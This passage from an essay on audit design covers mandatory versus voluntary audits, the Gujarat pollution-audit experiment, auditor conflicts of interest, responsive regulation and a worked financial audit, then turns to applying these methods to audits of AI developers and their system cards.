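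A little arithmetic shows what a mandate hides. Take a bank with 100 borrowers of equal size. Seventy keep careful books, and 2 per cent of such companies fail to repay. The other thirty are careless, and 12 per cent of them fail. If all of them have audits and the bank cannot tell them apart, it must treat each as an average risk:

(70 × 2 + 30 × 12) ÷ 100 = 5 per cent

The careful companies pay too much for their loans and the careless ones too little. If audits become optional and only the careful companies keep them, the bank can treat audited companies as a 2 per cent risk and the rest as a 12 per cent risk. In practice, some careful owners drop the audit to save money and some careless ones keep it because a lender insists, so the sorting is never this accurate. A compulsory audit also reveals some carelessness.

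In this example, the careful companies get cheaper loans although no company has changed its bookkeeping and just as many fail to repay. The British upgrades may likewise reflect better information about companies without any change in how they behaved. Over time, the signal could affect conduct, because a company has more reason to be careful if lenders notice. A mandate need not destroy the signal completely, because companies can still hire a better auditor than the law requires or have more of their affairs checked.

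The argument for a mandate is that an audit also helps people who don't pay for it. Banks, suppliers and future shareholders can read the accounts, so a company that considers only its own benefit may buy less auditing than would be best for everyone. Lennox compares this to street lighting, which few people would pay for individually. He accepts the argument but thinks it is weak where few outsiders rely on the accounts, as with many small private companies. A mandate is then worth having if the benefit to outsiders is greater than the cost of the audits plus the value of the lost signal. Credit ratings are not enough to determine this, because they cover only one kind of outsider.

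### Cheap audits and reluctant buyers

In 2003, the last year the audit was compulsory for them, the British companies that later dropped the audit paid an average of £4,270 for it, while those that kept it paid £5,680. The difference remained significant after Lennox and Pittman controlled for the size of the company and the audit firm it used. Lennox concludes that the companies that dropped the audit had been minimising the cost of something they did not want.

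This fits minimal compliance, but fees don't measure quality. Simple, tidy accounts take less time to audit, and a hard bargainer may get the same audit for less. The companies that stayed may also have paid more because worried lenders wanted extra work. Still, they had more money to save by leaving and chose not to, which suggests they valued the audit. Showing that the cheaper audits were worse would require comparing how many errors the auditors missed, or at least how many hours they worked.

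Evidence from the European Union, where the law requires audits of many private companies above a certain size, points the same way. In an article for ProMarket, Breuer, Le and Vetter report that crossing the German threshold makes a company 63 percentage points more likely to have an audit. Among audited companies, those just above the threshold were less likely to use a Big Four firm than those just below it, which had all chosen to be audited. Across the EU, when a country's mandates covered 10 percentage points more of its companies, the number of audit firms rose by 7 per cent, and many of the new firms were small. In Germany, the total paid to auditors grew but their average wage fell.

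The three economists conclude that companies forced to buy an audit tend to buy a cheap, lower-quality one. They found no significant gains in productivity, tax collection or people's well-being, and they name the audit industry as the main beneficiary. Their evidence is stronger than the British fees alone because it covers who the auditors were and what they earned as well as price. They still assume that a small firm usually does a worse audit than a big one. That is often reasonable for a complicated company, but a local accountant may know a family business better than a large firm would, and Bourveau and colleagues treat an auditor's nearness to the client as a sign of competence.

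The German mandate raised the share of companies audited by 63 percentage points, while the 1934 American law raised it by 8 at most. Most American companies on the exchanges had already bought audits to attract outside investors, but many smaller German companies saw no need to. A mandate adds the most audits where the fewest companies want one, and companies that don't want an audit have the least reason to choose a demanding auditor or use the findings.

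Ratings, fees and share prices also do not measure companies' internal checks. A company that bought the cheapest audit may have gone on checking its invoices as before, or may have stopped because the auditor would do it. A ratings agency could not tell the difference until something went wrong.

Financial audit is also unusual because many companies buy it willingly. A company that proves its accounts are honest can borrow more cheaply, so it recovers some of the cost. A factory owner gains much less by proving how much smoke the factory emits, since the people who breathe it are rarely his customers or lenders. Few factories would have an audit before a law required it, so a mandate could raise the share audited by much more than 8 percentage points, but nearly all of the new buyers would be reluctant.

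## Who picks and pays the auditor, and what follows a finding

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to have their emissions audited every year. The factories bought these audits reluctantly, and by 2009 they, the auditors and the regulator all agreed that the reports were unreliable. The mandate itself might have been at fault, but so might its design, since each factory chose and paid its own auditor. To test this, four economists and the state regulator changed the arrangement for half the factories while keeping the mandate for all of them.

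### The Gujarat experiment

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe an audit system whose rules looked strict. An auditor visited each plant in three seasons of the year, sampled its waste water and chimney smoke, and sent the results to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and had to renew their certificates every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed a false report could lose its certificate.

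Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although proper sampling at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, which suggests that auditors skipped some of the measurements and made up the results. The board's staff did not trust the reports and barely reviewed them, and factory owners went to court to have the requirement abolished because nobody followed up on the reports. Inventing readings is fraud, while the board's yearly collection of reports it did not believe was close to a pure compliance ritual.

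The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, and a lottery put 233 of them under new rules. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

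Late in the second year, the colleges also re-tested a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. In the table, "just under the limit" means between 75 and 100 per cent of the legal maximum.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Dust readings that auditors reported just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings that the colleges found just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
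| Share of all readings within the limit: auditors' figure minus colleges' figure | 29 points | 5 points |

Under the old rules, auditors reported 7 per cent of dust readings as above the limit, while the colleges found 59 per cent above it. An auditor who invents a reading has reason to put it just under the limit, because the plant then passes without looking suspiciously clean. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Of the 34 audit firms active in the second year, 15 worked under both sets of rules. These firms reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not depend on attracting more honest firms.

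About six months after the last audit visit, a separate survey measured emissions at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower under the new rules. The timing makes it unlikely that plants had merely cleaned up for the auditor's visit. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The difference depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. Capping the highest readings reduced it to between 0.11 and 0.14, although the researchers had reason to think those readings were genuine.

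The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the improvement came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the board's penalties, which gave only the worst polluters much reason to fear an honest audit. The board threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where a reading was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70 per cent where it was over ten times the limit. The dirtiest plants may also have had the cheapest improvements still to make, which would produce the same pattern.

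Because every plant was under the same mandate, the experiment is strong evidence that much of the false reporting came from how the audits were arranged. It cannot show what would have happened without compulsory audits, or which of the changes reduced false reporting. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the bonus mattered. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher pay alone would have achieved much, since an unsupervised auditor could keep the extra money without reporting more accurately. They tentatively estimate that the new rules cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, and they warn that the colleges might start colluding with the auditors over time.

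Nobody measured the plants' own checks. A manager who starts treating his waste water because he fears losing his electricity may still be no better at finding leaks that the auditor does not look for.

### How payment by the auditee distorts judgement

Suppose that an auditor expects future fees worth *F* from a client and has a chance *q* of losing them if he reports something bad. If he is lenient instead, he has a chance *p* of exposure, which would cost him *L*. Leniency pays when:

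*qF* > *pL*

Suppose, with invented figures, that an auditor's fees are worth $10 million, that he has a 50 per cent chance of losing them if he is honest, and that exposure for leniency would cost him $100 million. If the chance of exposure is 2 per cent, honesty costs him $5 million on average and leniency costs $2 million. Honesty costs him less once the chance of exposure exceeds 5 per cent. In Gujarat, random assignment brought the chance of losing the fees (*q*) close to zero, and the repeat readings raised the chance of exposure (*p*).

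Enron is the standard example of a large *F*. In 2000, according to widely reported figures, it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting. The consulting more than doubled what Andersen would lose if it lost Enron as a client. It also let Enron punish Andersen discreetly, by cancelling consulting work without attracting the questions that follow an auditor's dismissal. Andersen also had a great deal to lose from exposure, and its clients left after Enron collapsed. But a partner whose career depends on one large client may weigh that risk differently from the firm as a whole. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act later restricted the other services that auditors could sell to their clients, but clients still paid for their own audits.

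The fees alone do not prove that Andersen went easy on Enron. The evidence is stronger for credit rating agencies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans together, sold shares in the bundles, and paid an agency to rate how safe they were. According to Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, a bank that disliked one agency's rating could take its business to a more compliant one. An agency that refused to compete this way would have lost market share at once, while any penalty for bad ratings was years away.

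Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that come closer to isolating the effect of payment. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams at one agency and found that the team monitoring existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-minded team that issued them. The gap between their judgements predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that the companies paid and one that investors paid. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Honest mistakes about the economy would not explain that pattern, though they presumably contributed to the crisis too.

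Max Bazerman and his co-authors argued in 1997 and 2002 that auditors closely involved with a client cannot stay impartial even if they try. If they were entirely right, bonuses and penalties would do little good, yet the same Gujarati firms became more honest under different rules. But those firms had been deliberately inventing numbers, and an auditor who has to judge whether an AI company's safeguards are "adequate" has much more room for unconscious bias.

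Having the auditee pay the auditor also does less harm when the auditee needs to convince a demanding reader. Before 1934, American companies that wanted investors' money seem to have chosen their auditors carefully, and even in Gujarat there was some evidence that a reputation for accuracy let auditors charge more.

### Promises under surveillance and under threat

Gujarat's worst polluters seem to have responded to the fear of punishment, but it is less obvious that fear can make a company check itself. The US Environmental Protection Agency has a programme that offers lower penalties to companies that look for their own violations, report them and correct them. Companies that join promise to regulate themselves, but they may not do it.

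*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines when industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act kept their promises to regulate themselves, using a sample from 1993 to 2003. Plants were more likely to follow through if regulators kept them and their competitors under heavy surveillance, and if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to follow through.

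Surveillance and threats had opposite associations with self-regulation. One possible explanation, from crowding theory, is that a threat singles out a company, while surveillance of a whole industry does not, like the minimum that the experimenters imposed in Kosfeld and Falk's study. A threatened company also has a reason to promise whatever will end the threat. Alternatively, regulators may mostly threaten companies they already have reason to distrust. Short and Toffel took past compliance into account, but an inspector may know things about a plant that aren't in its record.

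In an earlier paper, summarised in Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008), the same two researchers found that plants that committed to self-policing had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. They found strong evidence of this at plants with clean records and none at plants with poor ones. Regulators also reduced their scrutiny of the plants that had committed. This is a reasonable reward for a careful company, but if companies keep such promises because they are watched, regulators may be removing what makes the programme work.

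In Gujarat, the dirtiest plants improved most under honest audits backed by penalties, while in America the plants with bad records improved least after promising to check themselves. This contrast fits the view that outside checks are most useful where self-regulation is weakest, but it is only suggestive because the two studies measured different things in very different countries. For AI, a law requiring audits of every large developer would resemble general surveillance, while an audit imposed on a single company after a scandal would resemble a threat.

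### Responsive regulation

A regulator that oversees both careful and careless companies could treat them differently according to how they behave. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, call this responsive regulation. (John Braithwaite also worked on the study of nursing homes.) They arrange the regulator's options in an enforcement pyramid, with mild measures at the base and harsh ones at the top. For a nursing home, the steps might be a conversation, a warning letter, a fine and the loss of its licence. The regulator starts low, moves up if the home does not respond, and comes down when it improves. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that a regulator will need to use the top measure less often if that measure is harsher.

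Enforced self-regulation is a middle course between leaving a company alone and giving it detailed orders. The company must write its own rules, which a public authority ratifies. The company then enforces them on its staff, and the state enforces them if the company does not. A chemical plant could write safety rules that suit its own processes, and its managers would have little reason to complain that the rules were impractical.

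This scheme resembles Brundage and colleagues' proposal to audit AI developers against their own safety policies, among other standards. Public ratification would stop a developer from writing an easy policy and passing every audit, but only if the officials who ratify the policy know enough to recognise an easy one. In AI, developers usually know more than officials do.

The evidence for responsive regulation is mixed. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (4)* (2020) summarises one reviewer's search of more than 1,000 articles, which found 24 separate cases where researchers had directly observed how the approach performed. It did better than the alternatives in eight cases and worse in six. In the other ten it did about as well, or the result depended heavily on how officials carried it out. If it were equally likely to do better or worse in each of the 14 clear cases, it would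 still do better in eight or more about 40 per cent of the time. The count also gives a small success the same weight as a large failure, and half of the favourable cases had no figures for the size of the improvement. Braithwaite, in *Responsive regulation*, cites several publications as evidence that the approach works, but a list of supporting studies cannot show how often it fails.

The review is more useful on how the approach goes wrong. Officials may pursue easy cases and avoid hard ones. Companies that have never heard of the pyramid may mistake escalation for bullying and become less cooperative. Bridget Hutter's research on railway safety is the most relevant to audit, because it concerns enforced self-regulation. It illustrates the danger that companies will have the systems the law demands but not apply them, or will employ staff who do not understand them. Regulatory Frontlines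 concludes that monitoring, more than the threat of a heavy penalty, keeps such companies alert. If that is right, enforced self-regulation needs something like an audit to work at all.

### Paying and supervising AI auditors

AI evaluators already face a version of the auditor's conflict of interest. They sign contracts with the companies whose models they assess and depend on them for access. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, has heard evaluators say, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* quotes her and describes several remedies.

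One option is pooled funding. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants companies and governments to pay into a common fund for evaluators, an idea that Anthropic has endorsed. The Gujarat experiment supports pooling only in combination with other changes. If each company still chose its evaluator, the fund would pay whichever one the company found most agreeable. Random assignment would solve that, but it needs a good supply of qualified evaluators with no ties to the company. Duflo and colleagues add that where an auditor must spend heavily to learn a client's business, assignments may need to last longer than a year, which gives the two sides time to grow close. A fund also can't force a company to let evaluators in, so they would need a legal right of access.

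The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risk loses its own money, so it has a reason to investigate properly and to charge careless developers more. Insurers have inspected steam boilers for this reason since the nineteenth century. Boilers burst often enough for insurers to learn the causes, but no insurer has comparable records of AI catastrophes. Insurers also cap their payouts. If a policy covers $1 billion and an accident does $100 billion of damage, the insurer bears 1 per cent of the loss and has little reason to worry about the rest. It would also ignore any harm for which a court was unlikely to hold the developer liable. Nor can an insurer's assessment serve as an audit if the insurer doesn't share it.

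Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University has proposed "regulatory markets", in which government-licensed private regulators compete for developers' business. The non-profit Fathom promotes a similar scheme using independent verification organisations (IVOs). In Fathom's version, the government decides what level of safety it wants, IVOs compete to find the best ways of checking for it, and an IVO that fails to secure it can lose its licence. Certified developers get some protection from lawsuits. This approach is attractive because specialists can update their tests much faster than a legislature can amend a statute. California and Connecticut have passed laws that provide for such bodies.

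Scholl objects that IVOs would compete on speed and price, as the rating agencies did, and offer only the minimum the government demands. The rating agencies also had government approval. He doubts that penalties would deter verifiers much, noting that the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX faced a fine of just $745,000 and that governments avoid destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. Random assignment would remove the temptation to please clients, but also the competition that is supposed to improve the tests. The threat of losing a licence over bad results is weak when the result in question is a rare disaster, because a careless verifier could go for years without one. The scheme also works against compulsory insurance, because the more protection from lawsuits a certificate gives, the less an insurer stands to lose.

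A public body could instead inspect the auditors, as the PCAOB does in accounting and as engineering colleges did in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues want such a body for AI. This remedy has the best evidence of all of them, because false reporting fell in Gujarat and investors gave more weight to company accounts after PCAOB inspections began. But the body would have to compete with developers and auditors for the same scarce experts, and politicians can cut its budget or replace its leaders, as the PCAOB's recent history shows. Auditors may also write their reports to satisfy the inspector. Siegel-Singh suggests a cheaper supplement, in which evaluators share their results so that other evaluators can judge the quality of the work. Some results would be too dangerous or too commercially sensitive to share widely, and an evaluator who hopes to work for the same developer may hesitate to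 criticise another evaluator's lenient report.

A law could also protect companies that report their own faults, as the American environmental programme does. Suppose a developer finds a fault and would be fined $10 million for reporting it. If the developer keeps quiet, it has a 20 per cent chance of being caught and fined $40 million, an expected cost of $8 million. It will therefore keep quiet unless the fine for reporting falls below $8 million, say to $5 million. But the discount also makes the fault cheaper to commit. A developer that could have prevented the fault for $6 million would have done so to avoid an expected cost of $8 million, but with the discount it would rather report the fault and pay $5 million. Legislators can limit this by refusing the discount for repeated faults and for faults that an auditor finds first. Short and Toffel's results also suggest that the discount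 will do less for companies with the worst records, which are the least likely to look for their own faults in earnest.

The last proposal combines a compulsory minimum with a voluntary tier above it. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy the law, and that assessors then find it harder to win support for deeper changes. A voluntary tier would let a careful developer show that it exceeds the minimum, as the British companies did when they kept their audits after 2004. The four grades of assurance that Brundage and colleagues propose could serve as the levels.

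Lenders rewarded British companies that volunteered for audit, but AI developers may have no equivalent incentive. Scholl expects some customers to prefer a lightly checked model, because they want new features and other people would bear much of the harm. Governments could create demand for stricter audits by buying only from developers in the voluntary upper tier. Legislators might then treat that tier as a reason to keep the compulsory minimum low, and the developers most in need of scrutiny would face only the minimum.

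## How a financial auditor reaches an opinion

Even an auditor with no reason to please the company needs a method for getting from its records to a conclusion he can sign. Financial auditors have developed theirs over generations, and it relies heavily on the company's own checks. Tarn Pumps, an invented British manufacturer, serves as an example here. It reports a pre-tax profit of £10 million on sales of £120 million, holds £7 million of stock (parts and finished pumps), and owes its suppliers £9 million.

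Tarn's management prepares these accounts, and the auditor gives an opinion on them. Auditors in Britain follow the standards of the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates them and adapts most of its standards from the IAASB's international ones. The FRC (2025) updated all its auditing standards in September 2025 and has revised several since. Under the FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 200* (2022), management must first accept responsibility for the accounts and for internal controls, the procedures by which Tarn prevents or catches its own errors. Management must also give the auditor access to its records and staff.

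### Breaking the accounts into claims

A company that reports £7 million of stock is making several claims, which auditors call assertions. Each can be false in a different way, so auditors need a separate test for each.

| Assertion | What could be wrong at Tarn | A direct test |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Some of the pumps in the records are not in the warehouse. | Pick pumps from the records and find them on the shelves. |
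| Ownership | Some of the pumps belong to a customer who has not collected them. | Read the sales contracts. |
| Valuation | The pumps are there, but nobody wants to buy them. | Compare their recorded value with recent selling prices. |
| Completeness | Tarn has left some bills out of its debts. | Pick deliveries and later payments, and look for each one in the list of debts. |

The tests for existence and completeness run in opposite directions. The auditor checks that the stock exists by starting from Tarn's records and looking for the goods. To check that the list of debts is complete, he has to start from something other than the list, because a missing bill won't be on it.

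### How large an error matters

The auditor next sets materiality, the size above which an error could change the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. The FRC's *ISA (UK) 320* (2025) suggests 5 per cent of pre-tax profit as an example for a manufacturer, which for Tarn is £500,000. It also suggests 1 per cent of revenue or spending for a non-profit. One per cent of Tarn's sales would be £1.2 million, more than twice as much. The FRC leaves both the starting point and the percentage to the auditor's judgement, so the threshold is a convention, and nobody has measured which errors would change the minds of Tarn's particular investors.

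Small errors can together be material, even if none is alone. Ten mistakes of £60,000 each, for example, would overstate profit by £600,000. The auditor therefore works to a lower figure, say £350,000, called performance materiality, which leaves room for errors he has not found.

Some errors matter whatever their size. If Tarn hid a £20,000 payment to a director, shareholders might care a great deal about who received the money. Auditors can set lower thresholds for sensitive items such as directors' pay, but the FRC accepts that they cannot design tests to catch every error that matters only because of its nature.

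### The audit risk model

The auditor cannot check everything, so he looks hardest where errors are most likely. He learns how Tarn makes and sells pumps, and asks how each assertion could be wrong. For example, a new electric model may have made the older pumps hard to sell, which makes the value of the stock doubtful, while a fixed monthly rent is much less likely to be recorded wrongly.

Audit risk is the risk that he approves accounts that contain a material error. Auditors often divide it into three parts:

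audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a material error would arise if Tarn had no controls. Control risk is the chance that Tarn's controls would fail to prevent or correct it. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests would then miss it. The auditor can change only detection risk, by testing more or testing better.

Suppose that he wants an audit risk of at most 5 per cent for the stock. He cautiously sets inherent risk at 1, meaning that an error is certain without controls, and judges that Tarn's controls would miss half of such errors:

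0.05 = 1 × 0.5 × detection risk

Detection risk may then be at most 0.05 ÷ 0.5, or 10 per cent. Of 100 balances like this one, all would start out wrong, Tarn's controls would correct 50, and the auditor would find 45 of the rest. If management corrected those too, 5 would still be wrong when he signed. If he did not rely on controls, he could accept a detection risk of only 5 per cent.

The FRC treats the mathematical model as an optional planning aid and risk assessment as a matter of judgement, "rather than a matter capable of precise measurement". Multiplying the three risks also assumes that they are unrelated. That is reasonable for a clerk's mistakes but not for fraud by a finance director, who can overrule the controls and then mislead the auditor about it.

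### Testing the controls

Tarn receives 6,000 deliveries a year. Each time, the storekeeper is supposed to count the goods and sign a delivery note, which a clerk uses to update the stock records and the list of debts to suppliers. The auditor wants to rely on this control but cannot assume that it works. PCAOB's *AS 1101*, the American standard on audit risk, lets an auditor set control risk below the maximum only if he has tested the controls he relies on. FRC's *ISA (UK) 330* (2025) requires him not only to ask staff but also to inspect records, watch the work or repeat it himself.

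He decides that he can rely on the control if it fails in fewer than 5 per cent of deliveries. He draws 59 deliveries at random and finds a properly signed note for every one. If the control really failed 5 per cent of the time, each draw would have a 95 per cent chance of looking fine, and the chance that all 59 did would be:

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

If 5 per cent of all deliveries failed the check, an auditor who tested 59 at random would have just under a 5 per cent chance of finding no failures. A clean sample of 59 therefore supports a failure rate below 5 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. With 58 deliveries, the chance would be just over 5 per cent. Under the FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), the standard on sampling, the auditor has to count a lost delivery note as a failure if he has no other way to check that delivery. Otherwise a company could improve its results by losing the notes for deliveries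 that would fail.

Strictly, 95 per cent confidence means that a sample this clean would turn up less than one time in twenty if the true failure rate were 5 per cent or more. According to the FRC's *Thematic Review* (2023), which examined sampling at seven large audit firms, auditors instead take it to mean a 95 per cent probability that the figure is free of material error. An auditor who already had good reason to distrust the storekeeper should still be less confident after 59 good notes than one who had no such reason.

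The auditor has to judge how many errors in the stock the control would catch if staff carried it out every time, because no formula converts 59 good notes into a control risk of 0.5.

### Testing the figures directly

The FRC requires auditors to do some direct testing of every material category in the accounts, even when the controls look good, because auditors may have misjudged the risks and managers can override any control.

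For the stock, he can treat each of the 7 million pounds as a separate item, draw pounds at random, and examine the pump or part that each one belongs to. This is called monetary unit sampling, and it makes expensive items more likely to be selected. His working threshold of £350,000 is 5 per cent of £7 million, so the arithmetic is the same as for the delivery notes. The table gives the number of draws he needs if he finds no errors, with an audit risk of 5 per cent and an inherent risk of 1.

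| Control risk | Highest acceptable detection risk | Draws needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no reliance on controls) | 5% | 59 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 45 |
| 0.2 | 25% | 28 |

Large firms also adjust their testing to inherent risk. The FRC's review found that they generally want the evidence from all their procedures combined to give 95 per cent confidence for the most serious risks, about 70 per cent for medium ones, and between 33 and 50 per cent for low ones. At 70 per cent, a sample of 24 items with no errors would be enough.

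Suppose the auditor finds, in one of his 45 draws, a damaged batch of parts that Tarn records at £4,000 but could sell for only £3,000. He must assume that the rest of the stock contains similar errors. The batch is overstated by a quarter, so he projects an error of 0.25 ÷ 45 × £7 million, or about £39,000. That is far below his threshold, but 45 draws were enough only if none of them contained an error, so he makes 30 more. He finds no other errors, and the projected error falls to about £23,000.

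He then tests whether the debts are complete. Among the payments Tarn made in January, he finds £620,000 for steel that arrived on 30 December. Staff had included the steel in the year-end stock count, but the signed delivery note stayed in a tray until the new year, so the debt was missing from the accounts. Profit is therefore £620,000 too high, which is a material error. The error also suggests that Tarn's controls over its debts are weaker than the auditor thought, and he has to decide whether he can still rely on them. His earlier sample didn't reveal the problem because the storekeeper had signed the note, as he was supposed to.

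### Why documented controls pay

As the table of draws shows, an auditor does fewer direct tests when a company can show that its controls work. This rewards self-regulation, because fewer tests usually mean less disruption and perhaps a lower fee. Checking 59 delivery notes can be worthwhile even though it saves only 14 stock inspections, because the same control also supports the figure for debts and a signature takes less time to check than a crate of parts.

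Some controls are cheaper still to test. An automated control works the same way every time unless someone changes the software, so the auditor may need to test it only once and then confirm that nobody has changed it. If a control has not changed and does not cover one of the most serious risks, he can rely on an earlier test and repeat it only every third audit. (Brundage and colleagues expect much shorter intervals for AI, because they think that changes to a system could make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks.)

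Undocumented care reduces an auditor's direct testing less than documented care does. Suppose Tarn's storekeeper has thirty years' experience and can tell a faulty casting by its weight. She may prevent more errors than the signed notes do, but she leaves no record. The auditor can watch her work, but this only proves that she was careful while he watched. He also cannot infer that she is careful if he finds no errors in the stock, because the FRC does not accept a lack of errors as evidence that controls work. Tarn can still get a clean opinion, but only after more direct testing. Very small companies are often in this position, and the FRC suggests testing their figures directly.

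Power argued that organisations reshape their work to make it auditable, and the auditor's arithmetic gives them a reason to. Signed notes shorten Tarn's audit and the storekeeper's judgement does not, so the finance director has a reason to favour the notes even without valuing paperwork for its own sake.

If the storekeeper signs every note without counting the goods, the auditor will do too little testing. All 59 notes look perfect, so he sets control risk at 0.5 when it should be 1. He makes only 45 draws from the stock, and the real audit risk is 1 × 1 × 0.10, or 10 per cent, twice his target. He could discover this by recounting some deliveries as they arrive. Recounting gives better evidence than inspecting signatures, but it takes longer and he has to be present.

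The FRC's review of sampling in eight audit inspections suggests that auditors sometimes reduce their testing too readily. Some teams had cut their samples because they believed other procedures had already given them assurance, usually without explaining why. In some cases the sample was too small to support a conclusion. Eight inspections are too few to show how common this mistake is, but one would expect it if relying on controls saves auditors work.

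### The opinion

The auditor asks Tarn to correct the £620,000 error. If Tarn does, profit falls to £9.38 million. Five per cent of that is £469,000, so he considers whether his original threshold was too high and whether he has done enough work for a lower one. If he is satisfied, he gives an unmodified opinion, which means the accounts give a true and fair view.

If Tarn refuses, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, because the error is material but affects only part of the accounts. The FRC's *Auditor's Statement of Responsibilities* (2026) calls for an adverse opinion when errors are both material and pervasive. Tarn would get one if it had left out bills all year, making its profit, debts and cash forecasts all unreliable. If a fire had destroyed most of the records, the auditor would probably disclaim an opinion, meaning he lacked the evidence to give one.

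The auditor does all this work to obtain reasonable assurance. For limited assurance, he would mostly question managers and look for odd patterns in the figures. He would probably notice if stock had doubled while sales fell, but he would be unlikely to find a delivery note in a tray. He would then report only that he had noticed nothing to suggest a material error, which could be true even if the accounts were wrong by £620,000.

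### Error and fraud

Tarn's missing steel bill was an error because nobody meant to leave it out. If the finance director had hidden the note to protect his bonus, it would have been fraud, and the accounts would have been wrong by the same amount. The auditor looks for material misstatements of both kinds, but fraud is harder to find because someone is trying to hide it. In *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, the US Securities and Exchange Commission has warned auditors against concentrating on the risk of error and overlooking the risk of fraud.

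Fraud also undermines the sampling arithmetic, which relies on the auditor recognising a bad item when he draws one. If 5 per cent of Tarn's sales invoices are fake and he misses the forgery four times out of five, each draw has only a 1 per cent chance of exposing the fraud. The chance that he finds no fakes in 59 draws then rises from under 5 per cent to about 55 per cent (0.99⁵⁹ ≈ 0.55), and he would need 299 draws to bring it back under 5 per cent. He would do better to write to the customers and ask what they bought, or to visit a warehouse without warning.

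The FRC does not expect auditors to be experts in forgery. They may accept documents as genuine unless they have reason to doubt them, and they have no power to search the premises. The FRC (2026) has revised its standard on fraud, *ISA (UK) 240*, to match changes in the international standard. The revised version applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2026.

### The expectation gap

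The expectation gap is the difference between what the public thinks an audit covers and what the auditor's opinion does cover. If a clerk steals £40,000 from Tarn, people may ask how the auditor missed it, but the sum is far below materiality and he may never have looked at the account. If Tarn goes bankrupt two years later because its rivals make better pumps, people may ask why he approved the accounts. He has to consider whether there is serious doubt that the company can stay in business, and report it if there is, but his opinion gives no assurance about the company's future or how well its managers run it.

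However, people who feel let down by an audit have not always misunderstood what an audit does. An auditor who tests too few items to support his conclusion has not met the standards, and better public education about audit would not fix that. When a company such as Enron fails soon after a clean opinion, outsiders usually need an investigation to tell them whether the auditor fell short of the standards or they expected more than an audit provides.

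Auditors' reports are supposed to explain what the audit covered, but the FRC (2026) found that they had become long and often full of boilerplate. In June 2026 it revised three standards to make the reports shorter and clearer. This may help investors who read them, but many members of the public will not read them.

A British auditor studies Tarn's internal controls to plan his own tests, and he tells the board about serious weaknesses, but his opinion on the accounts does not cover the controls. A company with poor controls can still get an unmodified opinion if the auditor tests enough of the figures directly and management corrects the errors he finds. Finding out whether Tarn checks its own work properly would require a separate audit of the controls, like the one American law requires of many listed companies.

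## Which audit methods fit the evaluation of AI models

An auditor of an AI developer would have to examine both what the company publishes about its models and the procedures behind it, because most of what outsiders know about a new model comes from its maker. Brundage and colleagues think much of the method could come from financial audit. They compare a company's accounts to a system card, the report that a developer publishes with a new model on its abilities, dangers and safeguards. They compare internal controls to the developer's safety and security measures and its records of how it used its computing power. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI models and might gain from more auditing, though they also describe the failures of financial audit at some length. Some steps of Tarn's audit carry over to AI better than others.

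### The company's statement

In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI rates all three models in the family, Sol, Terra and Luna, as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and says none reaches that level in AI self-improvement. It also says that its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risks. OpenAI is responsible for these statements, as Tarn's managers are for the accounts, and an auditor could break them into assertions in the same way.

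| Assertion | What could be wrong | A direct test |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The company did not run a test that it reports. | Pick results from the system card and find the logs. |
| Identity | The company tested one version of the model and released another. | Compare the tested version with the one customers use. |
| Measurement | The score is accurate but understates what the model can do. | Ask specialists to get a better result from the same model. |
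| Completeness | The company left out a bad result, or a whole model. | Pick large jobs from the computing records and look for each one in the company's reports. |

This step works well for AI companies too, although completeness is harder to test than it was at Tarn. Tarn's suppliers and its bank keep their own records of what it owes and pays, but an AI company may train another model without anyone outside knowing. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor examines a well-behaved flagship product and misses a riskier model that the company uses only for research or has adapted for one customer. They therefore want auditors to examine the whole company.

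### Criteria

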